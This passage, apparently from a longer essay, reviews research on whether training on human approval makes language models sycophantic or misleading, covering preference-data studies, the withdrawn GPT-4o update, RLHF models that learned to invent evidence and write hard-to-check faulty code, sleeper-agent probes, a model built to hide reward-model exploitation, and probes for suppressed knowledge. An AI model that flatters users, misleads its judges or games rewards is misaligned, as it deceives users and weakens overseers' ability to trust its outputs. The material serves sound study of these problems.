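Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if answer A has more of feature $i$, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they are equal. The researchers wanted to know the weight $\alpha_i$. The formula predicted 71.3 percent of choices it hadn't been fitted to, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model that Anthropic had trained on the same data.

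In every version of Sharma and colleagues' analysis, matching the user's beliefs was among the strongest predictors of whether an answer was chosen. But no single feature changed the chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, so an answer that matched the user's beliefs and otherwise equalled its rival would win at most about 56 percent of the time. Truthfulness also helped an answer win.

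The formula gives each feature one weight for the whole collection, so it can't show whether judges treat agreement with true beliefs differently from agreement with false ones. An answer that tells a well-informed employee he is right to take a raise matches his beliefs just as well as the refusal letter matches the beliefs of the man who fears the tax bracket. If judges rewarded only the first kind of agreement, the formula would give a weight somewhere between the correct weights for the two kinds.

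In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that bulls hate the colour red. For each one, crowdworkers without internet access chose between an answer that agreed with the user and one that corrected the user and explained why. To favour the agreeing answer, the researchers generated 4,096 versions of it and kept the one a reward model scored highest. The crowdworkers still tended to choose the correction, but less reliably on the harder misconceptions, which were those an AI model rated most likely to be true.

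These crowdworkers were judging answers to someone else's mistaken belief, so Sharma and colleagues expected them to be more reliable than the person who held it.

The reward model used to train Claude 2 rated an answer that agreed with the user's misconception higher than a bare correction 95 percent of the time. It usually rated a correction with an explanation higher than the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45 percent of the time. How often a correction loses therefore depends a good deal on how well it is written.

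### Agreeing with people who are right

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, separated deserved from undeserved agreement. A language model grades each answer. It first classifies each claim the user makes as valid, invalid, unsupported, contested and so on, then rates the answer's agreeableness on a seven-step scale from a strong challenge to explicit validation. The refusal letter and telling the well-informed employee that he is right would both score high on this scale, but only the letter would count as *inappropriate agreement*, which means failing to challenge a claim that calls for correction.

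The grader matched the majority view of three of the researchers on 275 of 299 test answers. In the other 24 cases, it flagged inappropriate agreement and the majority didn't, so it somewhat overcounts inappropriate agreement.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues applied it to 41,783 instances from three collections. The margin in the last column is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which the judge chose the less agreeable one.

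| Collection | Who judged | Chose the more agreeable | Tie | Chose the less agreeable | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers asked to judge as if the request were theirs | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website that compares models | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries, in a project on diverse values | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

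Ties were the commonest result everywhere. The margins also varied a great deal with the kind of claim:

| The user's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about morals or other people | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or other people | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The margin was often largest where the user deserved agreement. On invalid moral claims, it was strongly positive in one collection and slightly negative in another. If people simply liked agreement, it should have been positive everywhere. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that this weakens the idea that human feedback teaches models to flatter because judges generally prefer agreement. They add that a collection full of valid claims could still do some harm, because judges might reward agreement for the right reason and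 the model might learn that agreement itself is rewarded.

Some of the margin comes from judges who rightly disliked a bad correction. In 6.3 percent of the Chatbot Arena pairs, only the rejected answer wrongly challenged a valid claim, and in 2.2 percent only the chosen answer did. Voters chose answers that agreed inappropriately more often than they rejected them, but the difference was smaller. Only the chosen answer agreed inappropriately in 10.9 percent of pairs, and only the rejected answer did in 8.8 percent.

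### What the ties conceal

When exactly one of the two answers agreed inappropriately, judges chose it about 58 percent of the time in HH-RLHF, 55 percent in Chatbot Arena and 50 percent in Community Alignment. The preference for inappropriate agreement looks tiny across all pairs, at 2.3 points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. But in over 80 percent of pairs, either both answers agreed inappropriately or neither did, so the judge's choice can't show which kind of answer they prefer.

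Those are the pairs that matter for training. The 58 percent lean is close to the 60 percent lean in the earlier worked example, which strong optimization pressure magnified. The comparison is rough because the 58 percent figure combines many kinds of questions.

The grading is also uncertain. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues repeated the analysis with two other language models as graders, any two of the three gave the same verdict on which answer was more agreeable only 54 to 61 percent of the time, counting ties as a verdict. The overall margin was still positive in every collection with all three graders. Random grading mistakes would pull the shares towards 50 percent, so the judges' true lean could be somewhat stronger than the measured one.

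Any comparison is also limited because a judge can't reward a correction that neither model offered. A judge who sees two refusal letters, for example, can only pick the better letter. The main grader found inappropriate agreement in 42 percent of the answers that all three graders assessed. Since the two answers in a pair rarely differed in this respect, both must have shown inappropriate agreement in roughly a third of these pairs.

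### Judging advice about oneself

People seem to like agreement more when the question is whether they themselves behaved badly. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 participants in total. In the first, participants imagined being someone whom users of the website Reddit had judged to be in the wrong, then read an AI answer that sided with either that person or the Reddit users. In the second, participants spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a model that the researchers had made either affirming or not.

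In both experiments, people rated the affirming answers about 9 percent higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. They also became surer that they were in the right. In the live conversations, their rating of their own rightness was 25 percent higher than with the other model, and their willingness to apologise or make amends was 10 percent lower. Controlling for personality, demographics and attitudes to AI hardly changed the effects on these two measures, so the effects were not limited to a few gullible people.

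But each participant saw only one kind of answer, so their ratings are more like a user's thumbs-up than a judge's comparison of two answers. Some of those who approved of the flattering answer might have preferred the franker one if they had seen both. The standard of truth is also weaker than for a tax question, because Reddit's verdict is a majority opinion and, in the live conversations, nobody heard the other side of the quarrel. Cheng and colleagues also picked their invented dilemmas from cases where GPT-4o had disagreed with Reddit, which probably left out the most obvious wrongdoing.

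The preference for pleasing answers appears milder in comparisons of personal advice. *ELEPHANT* (2025), a related study, examined 1,404 requests for advice from three preference datasets. The chosen answers contained more emotional validation and more indirect language than the rejected ones, but they were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem.

*FIGS* (2026) objects to this way of scoring because it counts warmth as sycophancy. The validation score in *ELEPHANT* records whether a reply acknowledges the user's feelings, which an honest adviser can also do. She can tell the man that plenty of people worry about tax brackets and then show him the calculation. The result is therefore consistent with judges who like sympathy and don't particularly mind being corrected.

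### Length and assertiveness

Judges can also reward qualities unrelated to agreement. In some of Sharma and colleagues' checks, assertiveness predicted the crowdworkers' choices better than matching the user's beliefs did. The researchers had told GPT-4 to look for answers written in a "confident, commanding, or forceful" way that might lack nuance. The result fits the earlier experiments on confident human advisers.

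Wen and colleagues also count length among judges' weaknesses, but its effect is harder to isolate. Sharma and colleagues' features include concision and thoroughness but not word count, so their analysis can't separate a preference for long answers from a preference for informative ones. The closest experimental evidence is Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that AI systems lost their lead over debaters when held to a similar length and speed, though this concerns persuasion rather than approval.

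These preferences can distort measurements of flattery. If answers that agree with the user tend to sound more confident, because they have nothing to qualify, judges who like confidence will seem to like agreement. Sharma and colleagues' formula separates the effects of confidence and agreement, but only as accurately as GPT-4's labels allow. The margins in the Meta study come from comparing whole answers, so they also include the effects of any other differences between the answers.

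### Flattery that judges didn't ask for

Finished models flatter, but much of that flattery can be present before they are trained on judges' preferences. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three families of open models for sycophancy after each stage of training. Before preference training, when the models had only learned to predict text and imitate example answers, they already scored at least 92 percent as high as they did afterwards. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

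This means that a flattering model is poor evidence about the taste of its judges. It doesn't show that their verdicts were neutral, because one of the models already agreed with the user's opinions 91.8 percent of the time on a test before preference training, which left little room for an increase.

Flattery can also increase after training, without any judge's verdict playing a part. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models questions meant to tempt them to agree with a doubtful claim. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 points. It rose in all 14 models, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference. The effect is probably smaller in ordinary use, because the users were invented and the questions were written to suit their profiles.

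When judges do favour flattery, their instructions may be to blame. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to make an AI judge favour sycophantic answers. They asked Claude Opus to write a grading rubric for each value, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

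For each of 20 values, researchers trained two copies of a small model, one on the verdicts of a judge whose rubric favoured the value and the other on verdicts from a rubric that favoured its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, the copies trained for the values agreed inappropriately on 39.9 percent of test questions, and the others on 36.9 percent. The gap had grown from 0.34 percentage points after ten steps to 2.95. It was in the same direction for all 20 values and was largest for supportiveness, at almost 6 points.

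With 20 values chosen at random, the direction of the gap varied. So the experiment shows that a kindly worded instruction can produce flattery, but not how often developers write one. Instructions to human judges, such as those given to InstructGPT's contractors, could have the same effect.

### A measurement that would settle it

The average preference can be small even when judges have a strong preference on one kind of question. Suppose a fifth of the comparisons concern quarrels in which the user is in the wrong, with a margin of +23 points, and the rest have a margin of −2. The average is only +3. A developer who checked only the average might call the data almost neutral, but the model could still learn to take the user's side in every quarrel.

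The largest margin on false moral claims comes from Chatbot Arena, whose voters are real users, and Cheng and colleagues' participants were judging advice about their own conduct. Both results fit Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that people reward agreement most when the mistake is their own. But the three collections also differ in their questions, models and instructions, and some details fit the conjecture less well. When Chatbot Arena users made a false claim but seemed open to criticism, the margin was −3.5, so people who invite correction may well prefer it. Although Community Alignment was nearly neutral overall, its American annotators favoured agreement with false factual claims by 10.1 points. That figure rests on only 375 pairs, but a mistake about tax brackets is a false claim of this kind.

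To decide between the accounts, researchers would need pairs in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects him, matched for length, warmth and confidence. Half the pairs should concern true claims and half false ones. Two invented groups of judges show why both halves matter:

| | Choose agreement when the user is right | Choose agreement when the user is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 80% | 40% |
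| Group 2 | 90% | 60% |

Let $L_{\text{right}}$ and $L_{\text{wrong}}$ be the log-odds of choosing agreement in the two cases. If correctness counts equally in both, its weight is half the difference between them, and the bonus for agreement as such is their average:

$$\text{bonus for agreement} = \frac{L_{\text{right}} + L_{\text{wrong}}}{2}$$

Both groups give correctness the same weight, about 0.9. Both also reward agreement, with a bonus of about 0.5 in Group 1 and 1.3 in Group 2. Only Group 2 rewards agreement more than correctness, so only its verdicts would favour the refusal letter.

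The same pairs of answers should go to people who hold the belief in question, to laypeople who don't, and to experts. If only the believers prefer the answer that falsely agrees, the problem comes from letting people judge answers to their own questions. If the other laypeople prefer it too and the experts don't, the judges' lack of knowledge is enough to explain the preference. If the preference disappears when the answers are equally long, warm and confident, the judges were responding to how the answers were written, and they will probably prefer a correction written with as much care as the letter.

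## Does training on lay judgment make a system more misleading?

A judge who likes a pleasing answer can still find out that it is wrong, by checking the sum or asking someone else. That gets harder if training also makes wrong answers more convincing. Writers on the subject often run three outcomes together. For the man whose salary would rise from 49,000 to 52,000, they would look like this:

- *Agreement*: the model drafts the refusal letter he asked for.
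- *Persuasive error*: the model adds a neat calculation that applies the 40 percent rate to the whole of his new salary and shows him 8,000 worse off. A judge who had doubts about the letter now approves of it.
- *Deliberate deceit*: the model has worked out that he would be 2,000 better off, and gives him the false calculation so that he will believe otherwise.

Each outcome calls for different evidence. Researchers can test for agreement by changing the opinion stated in the question and seeing whether the answer changes to match. To test for persuasive error, they need people to judge wrong answers the system gave before and after training. Deceit is the hardest to show, because researchers would have to establish that the system had the right answer and gave a wrong one in order to be believed.

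### Wrong answers that more judges accept

Wen and colleagues tested for persuasive error with two models of about 7 billion parameters each. One answered reading questions from the QuALITY collection, and the other wrote programs for problems from the APPS collection.

Each reading question came with a passage of about 5,000 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model had to choose between the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, and argue for its choice. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, judged the answers. They could read the passage and had three minutes to decide. Ten students judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests. The researchers screened both groups, paid them more for correct verdicts, and didn't tell them which version of a model they were judging.

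Two separate RLHF runs started from the same reading model. One used a reward model trained on people's verdicts on arguments about questions like these (the "task-specific" reward), and the other used a reward model trained on the choices of Chatbot Arena users (the "general" reward). The programming model was trained with the hand-built substitute for a judge, which accepted any program that passed the two simplest tests.

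In all three runs, correctness barely improved, but the judges' verdicts changed a great deal:

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, in points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Judges' error rate, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

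The *false positive rate* is the share of wrong answers that judges accept as correct. Wen and colleagues calculated it only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so harder questions can't explain the increase. The judges' error rate with the task-specific reward was 58.5 percent, higher than the 50 percent expected from tossing a coin.

If correctness stayed exactly level, the table also shows how the extra approvals were split between wrong and right answers. Approving a wrong answer raises both the approval rate and the error rate, while approving a right one raises approval and lowers error. The increase in approved wrong answers is therefore half the sum of the two rates' increases, and the increase in approved right answers is half their difference. In programming, judges approved about 14 more wrong programs per 100 answers and no more right ones. With the task-specific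 reward, they approved about 11 more wrong answers and about 5 fewer right ones per 100 answers.

Judges used the full three minutes on the reading questions with either version of the model, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained one (558 seconds, up from 540), so the result wasn't due to less effort. Nor was it due to a few gullible judges, since the error rate rose for between 71 and 90 percent of all judges, depending on the run.

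### What the models learned to do

The reading model invented evidence for its wrong answers both before and after training, but judges found the later inventions more convincing. The earlier ones were sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. In one argument after training, about open-access publishing, the model made up statistics, and the judge accepted the answer because of them. The model also learned to quote real lines from the passage selectively, which is harder to catch because a judge who looks for the quotation will find it. It also stopped switching sides partway through an argument, as it had sometimes done before training.

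Before training, the programming model's wrong programs typically failed a judge's first test. After training, some passed all three to five of the judge's tests. One of these passed only 26.8 percent of the full set of tests for its problem. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3 percent, but its code was laid out so clearly that a judge could easily find the mistake.

The trained model's wrong programs had fewer separate parts and more tangled logic, so judges had to rely on tests instead of reading the code. The programs also had fewer of the errors that judges look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

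A model can learn all this without any notion of a judge. A program that passes the two simplest tests earns the full reward whatever else is wrong with it, so training removes only the mistakes that those tests reveal. The tangled code must have been a side effect, because the substitute judge ran the programs without reading the code.

### How far the result can be trusted

To test whether any further training makes a model more convincing, Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for true correctness instead and had people judge the results on 160 of the questions. The models were right more often, and the false positive rate rose much less than before. This suggests that the flaws in the original rewards caused the earlier rise.

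In the control experiment, however, approval rose only slightly or even fell. The reading model was not rewarded for explaining itself, and its arguments were so unconvincing that judges often said they were unsure. Part of its lower false positive rate may therefore be due to bad arguments rather than honest ones. The model is also a small example of a source becoming more accurate without winning over its judges.

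The task-specific reward model has a more serious problem. The paper lists its training data as the question, the two options, the chosen answer and the argument, and doesn't mention the passage. If the list is complete, the reward model couldn't tell a real quotation from an invented one, and could only reward arguments for sounding well supported. People do often judge chatbots' answers without seeing any source, but this reward model had less information than the judges it was supposed to stand in for.

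In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and experiments and concluded that "major bugs" may account for a significant portion of the findings. They think the bugs made the training unrealistic and very prone to *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score in a way its developers didn't intend. When they corrected the problems in one experiment, they found no support for the original claims. On the forum LessWrong, they add that they don't dispute the general claim that optimizing for human feedback creates incentives to mislead people.

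The corrected experiment leaves the size of the effect very uncertain, though it doesn't show what would happen in the others. The 24-point increase in false positives is therefore not a reliable estimate of RLHF's usual effect.

There are other reasons not to generalize from the study. The models were small and are now several generations old. The judges in the reading task were limited more by time than by knowledge, since anyone with enough time could have found the answer in the passage. They also judged one answer at a time, and Wen and colleagues say that more detailed feedback might be harder to exploit. No one seems to have published a successful replication with a newer, larger model.

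### The update that OpenAI withdrew

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 provides evidence from a commercial system about agreement with users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

OpenAI still considers the user ratings it added to the training useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But it says that users can favour agreeable answers and that the ratings probably amplified the shift. These users were rating answers to their own questions, an arrangement that Shapira and colleagues expect to be the most biased towards agreement. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and called the resulting answers "overly supportive but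 disingenuous".

Users' approval also influenced the decision to release the model. The update generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the checks before release tested for sycophancy, and OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than its expert testers' doubts.

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company knew something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

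This quick reversal is a reason not to count the update as a case of persuasive error, because the flattery was plain enough for OpenAI to recognise within two days of watching how people used the model. A model that had learned to hide its mistakes better might have passed the same tests and stayed in use. OpenAI didn't measure whether users believed more false things, and calling the answers "disingenuous" doesn't establish that the model had information showing they were wrong.

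The company has since promised to test models for sycophancy before releasing them, and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release even if users like the model.

### Models that compete for an audience

ChatGPT's users could compare its answers with what they knew about their own lives, but a shopper reading an advertisement has less information to judge it by. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two models of about 8 billion parameters, Qwen and Llama, to win over audiences in the shopper's position. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles.

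The audience was 20 invented people, all played by GPT-4o mini. They saw two messages about the same thing, commented on them and chose one, but never saw the original description, biography or article. The researchers trained the models on the messages that most of the audience preferred. In a second version of the method, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments. The researchers instructed the models to stay truthful throughout.

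Another AI model, GPT-4o, then compared 1,024 new messages per task with the originals and flagged false claims. For the version with comments, the results were:

| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained model | False claims before | False claims after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
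| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description did not specify the material. Another reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the article gave a toll of at least 78.

El and Zou emphasise relative increases, which sound more dramatic than the rates in their table. Qwen's "188.6%" rise in disinformation on social media was an increase from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. The abstract also pairs a 4.9% gain in votes with a 22.3% rise in disinformation, but the gain in votes is Llama's and the rise in disinformation is Qwen's. Qwen's own gain in votes in that run was about half as large as Llama's.

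In these results, a model's success with its audience is only loosely connected to how often it makes false claims. Qwen made more false claims about products but gained almost no sales, while Llama won more readers on social media and made fewer false claims. When El and Zou described the audience by age, income and education instead of by life stories, misrepresentation in sales still rose, by 18 percent on average, but disinformation in elections didn't change. They conclude that the strength of the effect depends on the audience and on the kind of fault.

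The researchers also asked real people to choose between product descriptions written by Llama before and after training. People preferred the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2 percent. Only about one in 40 of its descriptions contained a flagged falsehood. Even if people had chosen every one of those, that would explain only about 1.3 of the 6.2 points above an even split, so most of the advantage must have come from better salesmanship.

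El and Zou show that training on an audience's choices can increase the number of false claims, at least with some models and audiences. Their audience had no means of catching false claims, so they don't show that the claims became harder to catch. They note that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabrications, which might reduce the problem.

### Training for warmth

Judges may also make a model less accurate without preferring wrong answers, if they reward a manner that brings errors with it. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, provide some evidence for this, although they didn't train on approval. They took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and told GPT-4o to make them warmer while keeping the meaning and facts unchanged. They then trained five models to imitate the results.

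The models trained to be warm were wrong 7.4 percentage points more often than the originals on questions about general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The gap grew to 11 points when users stated a false belief, and to about 12 when they expressed sadness along with the question. The Oxford Internet Institute's summary for general readers, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), gives the example of a user who asks whether coughing prevents a heart attack. Most models answer that it's a hoax, but a warm one might call coughing "an interesting response".

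Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below, depending on the model and the type of question, so retraining alone doesn't explain the warm models' mistakes. The warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest, which lost 8.6 points on one test, so lost ability doesn't explain the mistakes either. The warm models also gave shorter answers, but adjusting for length reduced their average increase in errors only from 7.4 points to 7.0.

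One explanation the researchers offer is that warmth often goes together with avoiding contradiction in human writing. A model that learns to write like a supportive friend may also learn to tell white lies like one. If so, judges who merely like a kind tone could push a model towards agreeing with the man about his raise, even if they all understand tax brackets.

That last step is still a conjecture, because training on judges' choices could reward warm corrections as well as warm mistakes. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of kind disagreement, such as skilled therapists' replies. Their study is evidence that warm models agree with users more and make more errors. They had people rate the models' warmth, but didn't test whether people were more likely to believe a warm model's wrong answers.

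### Is any of it deliberate?

None of these studies shows deliberate deceit. Wen and colleagues call what they found "unintended sophistry", but "unintended" refers to the intentions of the developers, who didn't set out to train a misleading model, and not to those of the model. A small model may write a wrong program because it can't write a correct one.

Wen and colleagues tried to detect wrong programs from the model's internal activations, using a probe that other researchers had used on a *sleeper agent*, a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs whenever a certain trigger appears in the request. Given one flawed program and one sound one from the sleeper agent, the probe correctly identified the flawed one 99.3 percent of the time. On the model that had gone through RLHF, the probe did little better than guessing, even after Wen and colleagues tried to improve it.

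The probe may have failed because the model had no internal sign that its program was wrong, in which case it was making an honest mistake, or because the model had a sign that the probe couldn't read. Either way, the probe's success at catching a planted flaw is poor evidence that it will catch a flaw that ordinary training has produced.

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a model they had deliberately built to exploit the biases of reward models and conceal that it does so. They made it to test detection methods. It shows that a model can have such an aim and hide it, but not that training on judges' verdicts alone would produce this behavior.

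One comparison of public models found no evidence that training on lay judgment makes them more misleading. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) measured how often models faked an answer instead of complying with a request or refusing it. The comparison covered six models, some trained only on example answers and others also trained with direct preference optimization, a variant of RLHF. Those trained only on examples faked answers slightly more often, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. With so few models, the comparison could have detected only a large effect.

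### Feedback that restrains flattery

The strongest evidence that training on lay judgment doesn't always make a system more misleading comes from systems in which feedback seems to have had the opposite effect. One is GPT-4o before the April update, when OpenAI says the main reward signal still restrained sycophancy. That version was also trained by reinforcement learning on several kinds of reward, including whether users liked the answers. OpenAI doesn't say how much of the main signal came from human judges, so the case may show only that other graders can restrain the influence of human judges.

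More recent models also differ widely from one another. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues added a profile of the user, GPT-4o Mini gave far more unwarranted agreement, while Claude 4.6 Opus hardly changed. Anthropic still recruited people to choose between answers when it trained the later Opus 4.7, so a developer can apparently use human verdicts without producing a model that gives in to every user. But the comparison is between different companies' models, so it doesn't show what the human verdicts contributed. Yang and colleagues came closer to isolating that effect by following the same models through training, and in most of their comparisons preference training didn't increase sycophancy.

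All of this concerns agreement, which a developer can measure quickly and then train against. Persuasive error takes longer to measure, because people have to judge the answers and someone has to know which ones are wrong. Wen and colleagues needed 150 hours of human work to measure it for two small models. A newer model could score well on every test of sycophancy even if its remaining mistakes had become more convincing.

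## Does a system trained to please still hold the true answer?

Suppose a developer finds that approval training has taught a model to help people who misunderstand tax brackets draft letters turning down extra pay. If the model still calculates that one of them would be 2,000 better off accepting, and has only learned to leave that out, the developer may be able to recover the correct answer without finding better judges. But if training has replaced that answer with the judges' mistake, someone who understands tax will have to correct it.

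### How a probe works

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, its activations. To build a probe, researchers give the model statements they know to be true or false, record the activations $h$ at one layer, and fit a formula:

$$P(\text{true}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

This fitting sets only the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ and doesn't change the model. The researchers can then apply the probe while the model gives an answer they doubt. The model's activations can be more informative than its words. *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes* (2025) found that probes extracted a model's evaluations more accurately than asking the model for them did.

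It is hard to tell what the probe detects. A probe for the truth and a probe for what a typical judge would say fit easy examples equally well, as do the direct translator and the human simulator. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) adds that truth probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is. To rule out these alternatives, researchers need statements on which truth and common opinion differ, labeled by people who know the answer.

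Models can represent what is true separately from what someone believes, at least in simple stories. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024), a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in only one version of the story. Researchers can label the pitcher's contents and Noor's belief about them separately, and probe for each. *Belief-Sim* (2026) makes a similar distinction for real people, between judging whether a claim is true and predicting whether someone will believe it. When told about participants' beliefs, several open models matched the participants' verdicts more often than they identified the truth.

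Even a probe that gets every answer right may be detecting information the model never uses. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) therefore requires that the model also use the information, so altering the activations along the probe's direction should change the model's performance. The pattern the probe detects must also be capable of being wrong, since a model can believe something false.

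### Models trained to err on cue

The early evidence was encouraging. *Split Personality Training* (2026) credits Mallen and Belrose's work from 2023 and 2024 with showing that probes could recover correct answers from "quirky" language models when the models' outputs were wrong. The researchers built 12 datasets and trained models to make systematic errors only when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They could then fit a probe on prompts that a model answered truthfully and test it on prompts that the model didn't.

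They scored the results by *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen true item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives 0.5. The best probes recovered 89 percent of the gap between the truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75 percent on questions harder than those used to fit the probe. For example, if a model's own answers scored 0.9 without Bob and 0.3 with him, a probe that recovered 89 percent of the gap would score about 0.83 with him.

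Middle layers worked best. A plausible reason is that the early layers haven't computed the answer yet, while the late ones are already producing the model's output, which is wrong in Bob's case.

But a quirky model has to keep the right answer, because training still rewards that answer whenever Bob is absent from the prompt. If every judge shares the mistake about tax brackets, approval training may not reward the truth on any prompt.

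Two later studies looked at sycophancy itself. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) used probes to locate signals that a model was switching from a correct answer to an incorrect one. These models could evidently produce the right answer, since they had just given it. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) used a reasoning model's activations to predict the probability it gave the user's wrong answer relative to the correct one. The paper suggests that the model was actively suppressing the correct answer. That is possible, but a probe that predicts these relative probabilities may be detecting what the model is about to say rather than a belief it is holding back.

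### Recovering answers without better judges

Commercial training has also suppressed knowledge without erasing it. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) studied Chinese models trained to censor subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests. The Qwen3 models often gave false answers about these subjects but occasionally gave true ones.

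Casademunt and colleagues tested ways of getting more of the truth out on 90 questions. Three worked most reliably:

- They dropped the chat format and had the model continue a document in which an "Unbiased AI" was about to answer.
- They put 16 truthful answers to unrelated questions in front of the real question.
- They trained the model further on examples of honesty about unrelated subjects.

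The last two are especially informative, because examples that don't mention Tiananmen can't have taught the model what happened there. The model could also classify its own answers as true or false nearly as well as an uncensored model could. The strongest methods for getting truthful answers also worked on much larger models, though none eliminated false answers.

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. The most effective way to expose the secret was to write the first words of the reply and let the model continue. *Split Personality Training* instead trains a second persona inside the model to report what the first persona leaves out.

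However, a censor and a lay judge influence a model's training differently. The Chinese developers rewarded evasions on a known list of subjects, and the models may have learned to treat those subjects as special. A lay judge who is wrong about tax brackets rewards the mistake as if it were ordinary knowledge.

Part of the training may be possible without judges' labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) trains a model on labels the model generated itself, selected so that they seem to reflect a single concept. The researchers used this method to build an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet without any human labels. On average, it scored about as well as one trained on production-quality human labels, but it did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code.

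So a capable model may need people's verdicts less than the usual procedure suggests. But labels can agree with one another and still be wrong. If a model mistakenly applied the higher tax rate to a person's whole salary every time, its labels for a thousand different raises would still agree.

### Why a probe can miss an ordinary error

But when Wen and colleagues tried a probe on wrong programs from their approval-trained model, it did little better than guessing. There are three possible explanations.

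If this small model couldn't have written a correct program under any conditions, it had no true answer to recover.

The programming model may not have recognized its error. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) argues that truth probes may detect a model's own belief about its answer, which can differ from the truth. In that study, the belief signal predicted whether the model would retract a wrong answer. If the programming model believed its faulty program was sound, even a perfect belief probe would have classified the program as sound.

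*The probe had learned the wrong feature.* The basic method that Wen and colleagues adapted asks a model whether it is a helpful AI, subtracts the activations for "yes" from those for "no", and looks for that difference elsewhere. The difference might well identify a model trained to sabotage programs on cue, but it is much less obvious why it would identify a program that fails on an unusual input. Even between more closely related targets, a probe can fail to transfer. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compared sycophancy about facts with sycophancy about opinions. In a Gemma model, a probe trained on the factual kind scored an AUROC of 0.91 on the opinion kind, against 0.93 for a probe trained on opinions. In a Llama model, the scores were 0.61 and 0.92.

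Wen and colleagues' result is compatible with all three, so it doesn't show that approval training destroys knowledge.

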